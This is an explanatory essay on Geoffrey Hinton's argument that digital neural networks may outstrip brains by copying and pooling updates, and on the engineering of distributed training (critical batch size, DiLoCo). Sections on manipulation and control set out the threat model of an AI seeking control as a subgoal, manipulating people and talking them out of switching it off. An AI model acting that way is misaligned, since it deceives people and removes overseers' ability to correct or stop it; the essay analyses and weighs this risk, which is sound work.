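# The argument that digital intelligence may surpass biological intelligence and learn manipulation from human text

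## What Geoffrey Hinton argued, and the ideas it rests on

Geoffrey Hinton, born in 1947, is a British-Canadian computer scientist who has spent his career on neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units, loosely similar to brain cells, that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. Since the spring of 2023 he has publicly argued that neural networks on digital computers may be a better form of intelligence than brains, and may therefore overtake people. He also argues that they will be skilled at manipulation because they learn from human writing.

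### A change of mind

For about fifty years, Hinton assumed that making AI a little more like the brain would make it work a little better. In October 2023, he said on a panel recorded by CBMM (2023), a research center at MIT, that he no longer really believed this. His view changed as a result of work on energy use.

In his last years at Google, which he had joined in 2013, Hinton tried to build AI on low-power analog chips. A digital computer stores the strength of each connection in a neural network as a number in memory. In a brain, the strength is a physical property of the connection itself, and Hinton wanted chips that would learn in the same way, by varying how easily current flows through them. Joshua Rothman's *New Yorker* profile of November 2023, which Chip Scanlan republished with annotations, reports Hinton's estimate that such chips could use thirty watts instead of a megawatt.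 But nobody could copy knowledge from one chip to another. Each machine would "have to go to school", and whatever it had learned would disappear when the hardware failed. Hinton calls this *mortal computation*.

Thinking about analog machines changed how Hinton saw digital ones. Digital machines waste energy, but anyone can copy them exactly. He told the MIT panel he had suddenly realized that spring that they were "probably just a better form of intelligence", though one that needed too much energy to have evolved by itself. ChatGPT had also unsettled him. He once asked it to explain his joke that Fox News is an "oxy moron", and it explained the accusation of fake news and, after he pointed out the space, the allusion to the addictive drug OxyContin.

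Hinton told Google in March 2023 that he was leaving, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, and the news came out at the start of May. "I have suddenly switched my views," he said that week in an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he left partly because of his age.

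On 25 May Hinton gave a lecture in Cambridge called "Two Paths to Intelligence", about the mortal analog path and the digital one. The abstract, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), is a compact statement of the first half of his case. In February 2024 he gave the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024), titled "Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?" MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026) describes the lecture of the same title that he gave at MIT in May 2026.

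### How such a network learns

In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton explains to the political scientist Yascha Mounk how a network could decide whether a picture shows a bird. The input is a million numbers, which give the brightness of each point in a gray picture a thousand points wide and a thousand high. A unit in the first layer might detect a short piece of edge. Bright points on its left activate it and bright points on its right suppress it, so an evenly lit patch has no effect. Units in the next layer respond to combinations of edges, such as two that meet in a point and could be a beak. In higher layers, a possible beak and a possible eye in the right positions make a possible head. A *weight*, also called a parameter or a connection strength, is the number that sets how strongly one unit affects another, and everything the network has learned is in its weights.

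Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. At first, the network's answer is useless: 50 percent bird, 50 percent not. An engineer could change one weight slightly, check whether the answers improve on a few hundred pictures, keep the change if they do, and move on to the next weight. Hinton says this would eventually work, but would take billions of years.

*Backpropagation* does the same job for all the weights at once. Suppose the network gives 55 percent for "bird" and the picture does show a bird. The procedure passes the 45-point shortfall backward through the layers, using calculus to find the small change to each weight that would improve the answer slightly, say to 55.001 percent. The list of these changes is the *gradient*. For a network with a billion weights, this takes roughly a billionth of the computation needed to handle each weight separately. Hinton told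 Mounk that many people discovered the procedure, and that his own contribution, with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams in 1986, was to show that a network could use it to learn interesting representations, including the senses of words.

Suppose the engineer loads the same weights onto a second machine, so that the two running networks are *copies*. One trains on seagulls and the other on ostriches, and each computes its own changes. If the first computes an increase of 0.03 for a certain weight and the second a decrease of 0.01, both copies raise it by the average, 0.01, and each benefits from pictures it was not trained on. This is *pooling of updates*. It requires the weight to have the same function in both networks, so it doesn't work on analog chips, which each behave slightly differently.

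Analog machines would have to rely on *distillation*, in which one network trains to imitate another's outputs without access to its weights. Hinton, who helped develop distillation as a way to shrink large networks, explained it to Rothman using the example of an art teacher. A teacher who says that a painting is a Titian, but a peculiar one with something of Raphael about it, tells the class more than one who only says "Titian". Similarly, the pupil network learns from all the probabilities the teacher network gives. But distillation is still a form of education, which the Cambridge abstract describes as "a slow and painful process".

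Chatbots learn by the same procedure from text. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict each next word in mostly human-written documents. The correct word is already in the document, so nobody has to label anything, and trillions of examples are available. Hinton holds that this task forces a model to understand. A table of common phrases is enough to guess "chips" after "fish and", but a model has to understand a question to predict the first word of its answer. *Post-training* comes later and uses chosen examples, human ratings or task rewards to shape how the model behaves. Hinton's remarks on manipulation are nearly all about pretraining, and they leave open what post-training adds or takes away.

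### The argument in numbered steps

1. Digital computers can run exact copies of one model on many machines, and the weights survive the loss of any of them.
2. The copies can learn from different data and pool what they learn.
3. Backpropagation is a better learning rule than the brain's.
4. Digital systems may therefore become much more intelligent than people.
5. Human text contains the craft of manipulation.
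6. Models that train on human text acquire the craft.
7. Greater intelligence sharpens it.
8. More control is a useful subgoal for almost any goal, so a system that forms its own subgoals may seek it.
9. A system that can only talk could therefore still get people to act for it.

Few researchers would dispute the first two steps as descriptions of the technology. Pietro Perona of Caltech, who sat on the MIT panel with Hinton, listed the ability to pass learned parameters from machine to machine among the "unfair advantages" of computers. The dispute is over how much follows from these steps. In a BBC interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Hinton compared pooling to 10,000 people who all know a thing as soon as one of them learns it. In his abstract for *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he says chatbots learn thousands of times more than any one person. The University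 of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* describes digital systems as millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. The first figure concerns how much a system has learned, the second concerns how efficiently copies share it, and neither measures intelligence.

The claim about learning rules has weaker support. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), Hinton argued that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the brain has about a hundred trillion, yet the chatbot knows far more, which suggests it has a better way of getting knowledge into connections. But the chatbot has also had far more data to learn from, and the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from the learning rule and how much from the data.

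Hinton made much the same point to Mounk. A human life lasts about two billion seconds, so a brain has few experiences but plenty of connections, while a large model has to fit trillions of examples into about a trillion connections. He concluded that the two are "solving somewhat different problems". On this account, backpropagation is better at fitting a lot of information into few connections. He makes a more modest claim about *sample efficiency*, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. He told the MIT panel that earlier comparisons set an undergraduate with years of prior learning against a blank network, and that a large language model with its own rich background comes much closer to the student on a new task. Hinton also acknowledges that nobody knows how the brain gets its gradient, or an equivalent, so the third step compares backpropagation, which engineers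 understand, with a procedure that neuroscientists have yet to find.

Hinton therefore hedges the conclusion of the first half. In the Cambridge abstract, digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" and "may soon be much more intelligent than us". The second claim is stronger, since a system could acquire a great deal of knowledge and still plan or experiment badly. It also points toward *superintelligence*, a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The argument doesn't depend on consciousness. Hinton believes that current models are conscious, as he said in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, but someone who disagrees can still accept all nine steps.

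### Novels, Machiavelli and the off switch

Hinton's argument included the claim about manipulation from the start. At a conference in May 2023, days after the news of his departure, he said that AI could learn to manipulate people "by reading all the novels that ever were" and everything Machiavelli wrote, as Brown reported. On CBS that October, Scott Pelley asked him why people could not simply turn off a system that became malevolent. Hinton replied that the system, having learned manipulation this way, would be able to talk them out of it.

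In a later interview, Hinton shifted his emphasis to emotions. Once AI systems are emotionally smarter than people, he said in TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation*, "they'll be better at emotionally manipulating people". He also explained the source of the skill more precisely, saying that a model has learned "all those manipulative skills just from trying to predict the next word", because the documents on the web are full of people manipulating one another.

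To predict what a con man in a novel says next, a model has to represent what his victim believes, what she wants and which lie she would accept. Psychologists call the ability to work out another person's beliefs, wants and intentions *theory of mind*. Learning to predict text could plausibly teach a model this ability. Whether it does is a separate question from whether a model that can continue the con man's speech will use the same skill on a real person, but Hinton tends to treat them as one.

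Hinton also uses terms loosely. On CBS he went straight from "manipulate people" to "convincing people", though the two require different evidence. *Persuasion* is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fair or unfair. A doctor who uses accurate figures to talk a patient into a vaccination has persuaded her. *Deception* is causing someone to hold a false belief in a way that serves a goal, as when a car dealer winds back the mileage. *Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. A caller who plays on a widower's loneliness to get his savings can manipulate him without saying anything untrue. An experiment that only counts how many people change their minds measures persuasion, and showing manipulation requires further evidence about the method used.

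### Why a machine would want control

Skill at manipulation is dangerous only in a system that has a use for it, and Hinton argues that nearly any goal supplies one. AI systems lack people's built-in motives, such as food and survival, but designers who want an effective system will let it form subgoals, the intermediate aims on the way to a task. He told Rothman that one very general subgoal "helps with almost all goals: get more control". For example, a system whose task is to keep a company's servers running cheaply would benefit from wider access rights, a bigger budget and an assurance that nobody will shut it down halfway. A planner that ranks actions by how far they advance the task can choose actions that secure these things, even if no one asked for them and it has no appetite for power.

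LeCun, Hinton's fellow laureate, disagrees with him here. He told Rothman that the desire to dominate has to do with testosterone and nothing to do with intelligence. That is a good reply to the claim that intelligent things crave power, but Hinton's step doesn't depend on craving, and Rothman himself observed that ant colonies expand and kill their competitors without wanting anything. LeCun's stronger objection is that he expects designers to find it relatively easy to align a system's objectives with human ones. If an objective penalized unrequested control, the system would have less reason to pursue that subgoal. A system may also have reason to seek a little more control but not a great deal. Extra access rights may help with the server task, but an attempt to take over the company would probably get the system shut down.

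Hinton said in May 2023 that even if AI models cannot pull levers themselves, "they can certainly get us to pull levers". As an example, he said that a person who can manipulate others can invade a building in Washington without going there.

Hinton has no solution, though his idea of what one would look like has shifted. In the MIT abstract, the urgent task was to ensure that digital systems never want to take control. By April 2026, in Malay Mail's *‘Like a car with no steering wheel’* (2026), he was stressing that humans still have a lot of control but that there are very few examples of far more intelligent things leaving less intelligent ones free. In IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), he wants developers to build systems that "really care about us", as a mother cares about her child, but nobody has shown how to do that.

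### Facts and predictions

Researchers can already check much of this. Exact copying and pooling are matters of engineering, and researchers can see how much companies use each from how they train their models. Human writing clearly contains manipulation, but whether models learn to manipulate people from it has to be tested. Researchers can do this by testing models, varying the training data and running trials on people. They can only partly test the comparison with the brain's learning rule while that rule is unknown, but they can now compare how much brains and models learn from a given amount of data.

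Two of the steps are part fact and part forecast. Experimenters can test whether more capable models are better at manipulation, but only up to the strongest model that exists. They can also observe how current systems behave when extra control would help, which gives some evidence of how more capable systems would behave but doesn't prove it.

Hinton predicts that digital systems will become much more intelligent than people, and that such a system could gain power by persuading people. He has also given dates for the first prediction. Those dates need separate support, because machines could have every advantage he lists and still take five years or fifty to overtake people.

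## Theory: why identical digital models can pool what they learn

The advantage Hinton puts first is that identical models can pool their updates. This works because the gradient for a batch of examples is the average of the gradients for the individual examples. Ten machines can process 100 pictures each and average their gradients, and the result is the same as if one machine had processed all 1,000, as long as the ten start from identical weights.

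### One step of pooling

Let w stand for the complete list of a model's weights, and suppose that N machines each hold a copy. Every machine receives different data. Copy 1 computes a gradient g₁ from its data, copy 2 computes g₂, and so on up to g_N. The machines exchange their gradients, average them, and all make the same change:

new w = w + η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. (Textbooks define the gradient as the direction in which the error rises, so they write a minus sign where this formula has a plus.) Since every machine adds the same numbers to the same starting weights, the copies stay identical and can go on to the next batch.

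Engineers call this *data parallelism* and used it on a large scale years before ChatGPT. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) mentions a program for the video game Dota 2 that learned from tens of thousands of games running in parallel.

For one step, pooling the copies' gradients gives exactly the same result as training a single model on all the data. The match weakens if the copies keep learning separately, because each then computes its gradient for weights that the others no longer have. Engineers have found ways to let copies take many steps between exchanges, but the simple argument covers only copies that stay identical.

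Averaging the weights of two networks that learned separately can destroy what both learned, as a small example shows. Each network has two inputs, the brightness on the left and right of an image patch, and two units between input and output. In network A, unit 1 responds to the left side and affects the output with a weight of +1, while unit 2 responds to the right side with a weight of −1. The output is left minus right. Network B computes the same output with the roles swapped, so unit 1 responds to the right side with −1 and unit 2 to the left side with +1. Averaging the two networks weight by weight makes both output weights zero, so the output is zero for every patch. Exchanging updates also fails, because a change that improves unit 1 in network A alters the wrong unit in network B.

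Copying what was learned would be harder between two brains than between two analog chips, because the brains' connections don't correspond one to one. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of Hinton's lecture at Queen's University, reports his point that the connection strengths in one brain suit only that brain's own neurons and wiring. Two analog chips could share a wiring diagram, but a component on one chip might pass 5 percent more current than its twin at the same setting, and learning would have adjusted the weights around it to compensate. If those weights were copied to the second chip, they would still compensate for the extra current, even though that chip doesn't have it.

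### What mortal hardware gains and loses

Engineers built computers to behave identically so that people could tell them exactly what to do. Hinton observes that a computer that learns what to do no longer needs to behave identically to others. Designers could stop separating software from hardware and let each machine exploit the quirks of its own parts.

Analog hardware would be more energy-efficient than digital hardware. To multiply two 16-bit numbers, a digital chip needs on the order of 16 × 16 = 256 operations on single bits, which explains the factor of 256 in the Stellar Moments summary. An analog chip can represent one number as a voltage and the other as how easily a component conducts. The current that flows is the product, and where several wires join, the currents add up. Units in a neural network mostly multiply inputs by weights and add the results, and analog hardware does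 both with very little energy.

*Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) makes the energy argument in more detail. It starts from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit: Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The minimum applies to any machine, analog or digital. The minimum for erasing every bit of a model with a trillion 16-bit weights is only about 0.00000005 joules, so the principle alone gives little reason to prefer mortal hardware.

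Their stronger point is that an ordinary computer stores the weights in one place and calculates in another, and moving data between the two takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic. A chip can avoid moving the weights if the component that stores each weight also does the multiplying. One such design is a memristor crossbar, a grid of components whose resistances store the weights.

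Ororbia and Friston then define mortality formally using the *Markov blanket*, the set of states through which the inside of a system and its surroundings affect each other. A cell's membrane plays this role. A living thing has to maintain this boundary or it stops existing. According to the free energy principle, it does so by minimizing variational free energy, which is high when the system's internal model predicts its sensations badly. Ororbia and Friston treat inference, learning and selection as parts of this one process by which a system keeps itself going. In their framework, an organism's knowledge is for maintaining its particular body. A computer can simulate the same inference, but it uses additional energy to move data to and from memory.

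Unlike Hinton, Ororbia and Friston conclude from this that artificial general intelligence may require mortal computation, because they tie intelligent behavior to a system's persistence in an environment that could destroy it. They also regard a finite life as one reason people teach and pass on what they know. Hinton suggests that digital intelligences should be less susceptible to religion and wars because they are immortal and did not evolve. There is little evidence for either view. Ororbia and Friston say only that mortality "may be necessary", and the progress of ordinary copyable models since 2023 makes it harder to argue that it is.

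Mortal hardware is also hard to train. To pass an error backward correctly, backpropagation needs an accurate description of how each unit responds, and nobody has one for a chip full of quirks. Researchers have therefore looked for procedures that don't need it. In 2022 Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which has no backward pass and adjusts each layer using only what is available at that layer. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) extends it and describes the result as potentially promising for analog chips, with large energy savings but a program that nobody can copy to millions of devices. Hinton concedes, however, that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware. On his account, then, a mortal machine uses less energy but gives up both pooling and the best available learning procedure.

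### Learning from outputs

When the weights of two machines don't correspond, the machines can share what they learn only through distillation, which trains one to match the other's outputs. This works because the outputs, unlike the weights, have the same meaning on both machines. The answer "bird", for example, means the same on each.

In the Queen's lecture, according to Stellar Moments, Hinton estimated that a spoken sentence carries about 100 bits of information. A digital model can give far more to a model it is training, because it can share a probability for each of some 32,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) that could come next. Even the very small probabilities are informative. For example, they show that a BMW is more like a garbage truck than like a carrot.

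At 16 bits each, 32,000 probabilities take up 512,000 bits per token, about as much information as 5,000 sentences. Copying the weights of a trillion-weight model transfers 16 trillion bits. The pupil would have to train on the teacher's probabilities for about 31 million tokens to receive that many bits, and even then it would have learned only how the teacher responds to those tokens. The pupil also has to be trained, while a copied model works as soon as the file arrives.

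A human teacher can't show her pupils even the probabilities of the words she might have said. They hear only the word she chose, and have to guess which others she considered and how close they came. Distillation between digital machines is therefore much faster than human education, and Hinton's description of education as slow and painful applies mainly to people and to any mortal machines that might resemble them.

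### A trillion weights by cable and by voice

Digital models can share what they learn over a network much faster than people can by speaking. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which a 400-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in 40 seconds.

In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) measured an average information rate of about 39 bits a second for speech. One bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. The 17 languages they studied carry between 5 and 8 bits per syllable, equivalent to choosing from 32 to 256 equally likely syllables, according to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*. Languages with less information per syllable are spoken at more syllables a second, so the information rate hardly varies. At 39 bits a second, conveying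 1.6 × 10¹³ bits would take about 13,000 years of uninterrupted talking.

The cable is about ten billion times faster, which agrees with the "billions of times" in the Queen's lecture. Hinton's own figure for the amount exchanged is lower. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits". Sending that much would take two and a half seconds by cable and about 800 years by voice.

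These figures exaggerate how much more knowledge the cable carries. Suppose a copy computes its update from a million tokens of text. With a vocabulary of 32,000, each token takes at most 15 bits, so the text takes at most 15 million bits, and a person could read it aloud in about four and a half days. The update is the result of a fixed calculation on this text and on weights that every other copy already has. Any other copy could therefore reconstruct all 16 trillion bits of the update from the text, which is about a million times smaller.

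Pooling mainly saves work. If 10,000 copies each sent another copy a text, the recipient would have to run backpropagation on all 10,000 texts. With pooling, each copy processes its own share and the others receive the result. People can also send each other texts, but every reader still has to study them. This advantage is smaller than ten billion to one, but it grows with the number of copies, up to a point.

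People also communicate more than the low bit rate of speech suggests. Neil Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, gives an example he heard from the playwright Beau Willimon. A man whose partner's mother is seriously ill comes home and finds his partner sitting silently on the sofa. He goes into the kitchen to make her favorite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she realizes that he knows what has happened and bursts into tears, though neither of them has spoken. Lawrence also cites the six-word story credited to Ernest Hemingway, "For sale: baby shoes, never worn". At Hinton's rate of about 6 bits a word, the story is 36 bits, less than a second of speech, and the reader infers the rest of what happened.

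This works only if the listener already has the knowledge the message relies on. Six words can move a reader who knows what a child's death means to parents, but they can't teach organic chemistry to someone who has never studied it. Identical copies also share more background than any two people do, because their weights are the same. Shared knowledge therefore narrows the gap between people and digital models when two people know each other well, but much less when a teacher is explaining a subject that is new to the student, which is the case Hinton has in mind.

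### How many copies are useful

In practice, running a thousand times as many copies of a model makes it learn less than a thousand times faster, because the copies begin to repeat one another. A gradient from a few examples is mostly noise, because it reflects whatever happened to be in those examples. Averaging over more examples cancels the noise. But once the average is close to the true gradient, the one for all possible data, more examples barely change it.

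McCandlish and colleagues turned this into a formula. Let G be the true gradient, H a matrix that describes how the error surface curves, and Σ the variation in the gradient from one example to the next. If the machines average over B examples and take a step of size ε, the expected error afterward is approximately

L − ε|G|² + ½ε² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

where L is the error before the step. The middle term is the gain from moving in the right direction. The last term is the penalty for overshooting, and the part of it that comes from noise shrinks as B grows, so a larger batch permits a longer step. Choosing the best step size gives

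progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + B_noise/B)

The *gradient noise scale*, B_noise, is tr(HΣ) divided by GᵀHG, which is roughly the ratio of noise to signal in the gradient of a single example. The table uses a noise scale of 1,000. Its last column compares how much progress each example contributes with how much it would contribute in a very small batch.

| Examples pooled | Progress per step, share of maximum | Progress per example, share of maximum |
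|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 99% |
| 100 | 9% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 1% |

Up to a batch of about 1,000 examples, using ten times as many copies gives several times the progress per step. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples gives less than twice the progress, and larger batches add almost nothing. The turning point is called the *critical batch size*. For a whole training run at that size, the theory predicts twice as many steps as the fastest possible run and twice as much data as the run that needs the least data.

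The formula also implies that pooling is less immediate than in Hinton's comparison to 10,000 people who all know a thing as soon as one of them learns it. Averaging divides each copy's contribution by the number of copies. A larger batch allows a longer step, which makes up for this while the batch is small but not once it exceeds the noise scale. With a noise scale of 1,000 and ten examples per copy, a fact that appears in only one of 10,000 copies' examples changes the shared weights one hundredth as much as it would change the weights of a copy training alone. The other copies still gain from it, but a rare fact may have to appear many times before they all know it.

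McCandlish and colleagues admit that their derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions". For example, it considers only the next training step and assumes that the engineers have chosen the best step size. So they tested it by training networks at many batch sizes on eight kinds of task, and found that a simplified noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. The critical batch size ranged from 20, for a network that compressed and reconstructed photographs of house numbers, to over 10 million observations, for one that played five-against-five matches of Dota 2. The Dota 2 figure is only a lower bound, because the team had too few computers to test larger batches.

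Much of this variation supports Hinton's argument. The critical size tends to be larger for harder tasks, where examples have less in common, and it typically grows by a factor of ten or more during training. A network first learns the patterns that nearly every example shows, which takes only a few copies. The remaining patterns are rarer and more varied, so more copies can contribute something different. At Queen's, Hinton imagined a thousand students who each take a different course and share their weights until they all know every course. Courses that overlap so little would be well suited to pooling, as long as the students shared often enough to stay identical.

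There are now more direct measurements for language models. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with between 85 million and 1.2 billion weights on web text. The critical batch size depended mainly on the amount of training data and very little on model size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their fitted rule as 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens, and uses it to set batch sizes for its own runs. The rule gives a batch of about 390,000 tokens for a billion training tokens, and about 4 million for the 152 billion used in the longest of those runs.

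By this rule, ten times as much data raises the useful batch size only about threefold. Training therefore takes about 3.4 times as many sequential steps, and extra copies can't remove that delay. At 10 trillion tokens, far beyond what Zhang and colleagues measured, the rule would give a batch of about 30 million tokens. If each copy handles 8,000 tokens per step, that batch would occupy about 3,700 copies. Hinton's "thousands of identical digital agents" is therefore about right, but a million copies on the same training run would mostly duplicate one another's work.

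*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, questions whether the noise scale is reliable enough to guide training, because it rests on strong assumptions. The paper measured the critical size directly in models of 1 billion and 7 billion weights and found that it grew in the same pattern during training in both. The researchers then trained a 1-billion-weight model with a batch that grew along with the critical size. That model did slightly better than the original with 43 percent fewer steps. Better scheduling can thus make pooling more effective, although the critical size still limits it.

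The limit applies to speed. A model can still absorb more data by training for longer, so the limit doesn't contradict the claim that a chatbot has learned thousands of times more than any one person. But the theory doesn't support the claim that intelligence will grow in proportion to the number of copies.

### Lawrence: a difference in kind

Hinton takes the bandwidth gap as a reason to call digital intelligence better. Lawrence, the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Cambridge, had pointed out the same gap six years earlier, but he concluded that it makes human and machine intelligence different in kind.

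Lawrence's measure is the *embodiment factor*, the rate at which a system computes divided by the rate at which it communicates. He estimated that a 2017 desktop computer performed about 10 billion calculations a second and communicated a billion bits a second, which gives a factor of 10. For a person he used 10¹⁸ calculations a second, an estimate of what simulating a brain would take, and 100 bits a second, which gives 10¹⁶. A person can therefore communicate only a tiny fraction of what her brain computes. Lawrence compares human intelligence to a Formula 1 engine in a car with bicycle tires, which takes extraordinary control to drive.

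The estimate for the brain is very uncertain, as he says, but the contrast would hold even if the brain did a thousand times less computation, because its factor would still be 10¹³. A modern machine that performed 10¹⁵ calculations a second and used the 400-gigabit link from the earlier example would have a factor of 2,500. In a July 2026 talk, Lawrence (2026) expressed the factor as a length of time, 20 minutes for a machine and 5 billion years for a person.

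Lawrence thinks that this restriction has shaped the human mind. People have no shared model of the world to consult, so each person has to build their own, including models of other people. They use much of their intelligence to work out what others intend and to choose the few words or gestures that will have the right effect, like the man with the kettle. Machines that can exchange everything don't face this pressure. Lawrence suggests that something able to share all its thoughts is arguably no longer distinct from whatever it shares them with. On that view, 10,000 pooled copies are more like one system with 10,000 sensors than like a very well-informed society.

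He also defines the more intelligent of two agents with the same goal and information as the one that achieves the goal with fewer resources, such as energy. A person and a pooled model rarely have the same information, and the model may use far more energy, so this definition gives no general answer about which is more intelligent. In the abstract of his talk *Narrowing the Intelligence Gap*, Lawrence (2019) called one difference between the two "a more fundamental difference that may never be overcome".

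Someone who agrees with Hinton can accept most of this. Two systems that work in entirely different ways can still be compared on the same task, such as an exam, a chess game or a sales pitch, and one can do better every time. Hinton's most careful claim is that digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge, and a difference in kind doesn't count against that claim. Lawrence's account of why people became good at reading one another also doesn't rule out machines learning to do it another way, such as by training on human writing.

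Lawrence's argument is a stronger objection to the inference from acquiring knowledge to being "much more intelligent than us". If intelligence depends on the goal and the resources, a wide lead in one kind of task doesn't establish a lead in the others.

Lawrence still worries about machines. Psychologists often divide the mind into a fast, largely unconscious System 1 and a slower, conscious System 2. Lawrence describes machine intelligence as a "System Zero", which can influence people's behavior through System 1 without their noticing. He concludes that non-sentient intelligence is the kind to fear. His worry is close to Hinton's about manipulation, but it doesn't require machines to surpass people.

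## Engineering evidence: how AI systems share knowledge in practice

Copies of a model routinely pool their updates during training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which no copy takes its next step until all of them have sent their updates. One slow or broken chip therefore holds up the rest. The chips are usually in one place because the copies exchange a full set of gradients at every step.

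Hinton claimed more than this in May 2023, when he said, as Brown reported, that "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." This is roughly right for the copies in a training run. But copies of a chatbot that are talking to users at the same time learn very little from one another, and a listener is more likely to think he means those.

### Training with few exchanges

Copies that train separately drift apart, and averaging networks that have drifted too far can destroy what they learned. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found that language models tolerate a good deal of drift. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication. At the start of each round, all the copies load the same weights, w. Each then trains alone on its own data for several hundred steps and ends up with different weights, w₁, w₂ and so on up to w_N. The copies report how far they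 have moved, and the average is

shared change = [(w₁ − w) + (w₂ − w) + … + (w_N − w)] / N

A second optimizer applies this change to w. It uses momentum, carrying over part of the movement from earlier rounds, which worked better than simply adding the average. All the copies then load the result and begin the next round.

In the main experiment, eight copies of a model with 150 million weights exchanged their changes once every 500 steps. The final model had a perplexity of 15.02, which means it was about as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among 15 equally likely ones. Conventional pooling, with the same data and computation but an exchange at every step, gave a slightly worse 15.30. One copy that worked through the same amount of data by itself reached a slightly better 14.72, but took eight times as long.

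Averaging probably works because the copies start every round with the same units in the same roles, and a few hundred steps are too few to change those roles. Longer separation hurts performance slightly. Perplexity was 2.9 percent higher when the copies exchanged changes every 1,000 steps than when they exchanged them every 50.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) reduces the traffic between copies in three ways. The copies exchange a few layers at a time, keep training during the exchange, and round each number they send to four bits. Two copies of a billion-weight model trained on 250 billion tokens and exchanged each layer once every 100 steps. They sent 11 terabytes in total, while conventional pooling would have sent 4,418, and the error on unseen text was the same. The paper estimates that over a one-gigabit link the conventional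 run would take 1,097 hours and the new method less than nine.

Both versions still made fast copies wait for slow ones. Decoupled DiLoCo, the 2026 version, removes the wait by letting eight groups of chips train at their own speeds. A central program merges the updates that have arrived, giving more influence to groups that have processed more data. A group that fails can rejoin later with the current weights. A model with 5 billion weights, trained this way on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 percent on a set of text tests, compared with 70.1 percent for conventional training. Tests of models with up to 9 billion weights gave similar results.

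The failures in these experiments were simulated, but Google has also used the method over real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization.

The largest of these runs with published test scores took place outside any one company's data centers. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with suitable hardware could take part, and up to 20 participants contributed to each round. They sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 numbers in an update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This averages 14 bits for every 64 numbers, compared with 2,048 bits for a full update at 32 bits per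 number, which makes the update 146 times smaller. Participants kept what they had left out and added most of it to their next update, so a small change that persisted would eventually be sent. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication.

| System | Copies | Steps between exchanges | Reduction in traffic | Quality, compared with pooling at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
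| DiLoCo (2023) | 8 | 500 | 500 times | Perplexity 15.02 against 15.30 (lower is better) |
| Streaming DiLoCo (2025) | 2 | 100 | 400 times | Error 2.45 against 2.45 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 8 | 24 | About 100 times | Text tests 69.8% against 70.1% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Up to 20 | 30 | About 4,400 times | No controlled comparison |

The last traffic figure is the 146-fold compression multiplied by the 30 steps between exchanges. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 model, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 did better on several other tests. It dates from 2023 and its developers used different data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of infrequent exchanges. Larger models may also be possible. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pretraining a 107-billion-weight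 model over a one-gigabit network.

### The price of more copies

Quality falls as the number of copies rises, although the loss is smaller in larger models. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained models of seven sizes with one, two, four and eight copies that exchanged updates every 30 steps. With eight copies, the error was 3.9 percent higher than in conventional training for a model of 35 million weights, but only 1.1 percent higher for one of 2.4 billion. With two copies, the larger model did slightly better than it did with conventional training.

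Some of that success does not come from sharing, because a single copy trained with DiLoCo's second optimizer also did better than conventional training at every size. A fairer test of separation therefore compares eight copies with one, both trained with DiLoCo. For the 2.4-billion-weight model, the error with eight copies was about 1.5 percent higher than with one.

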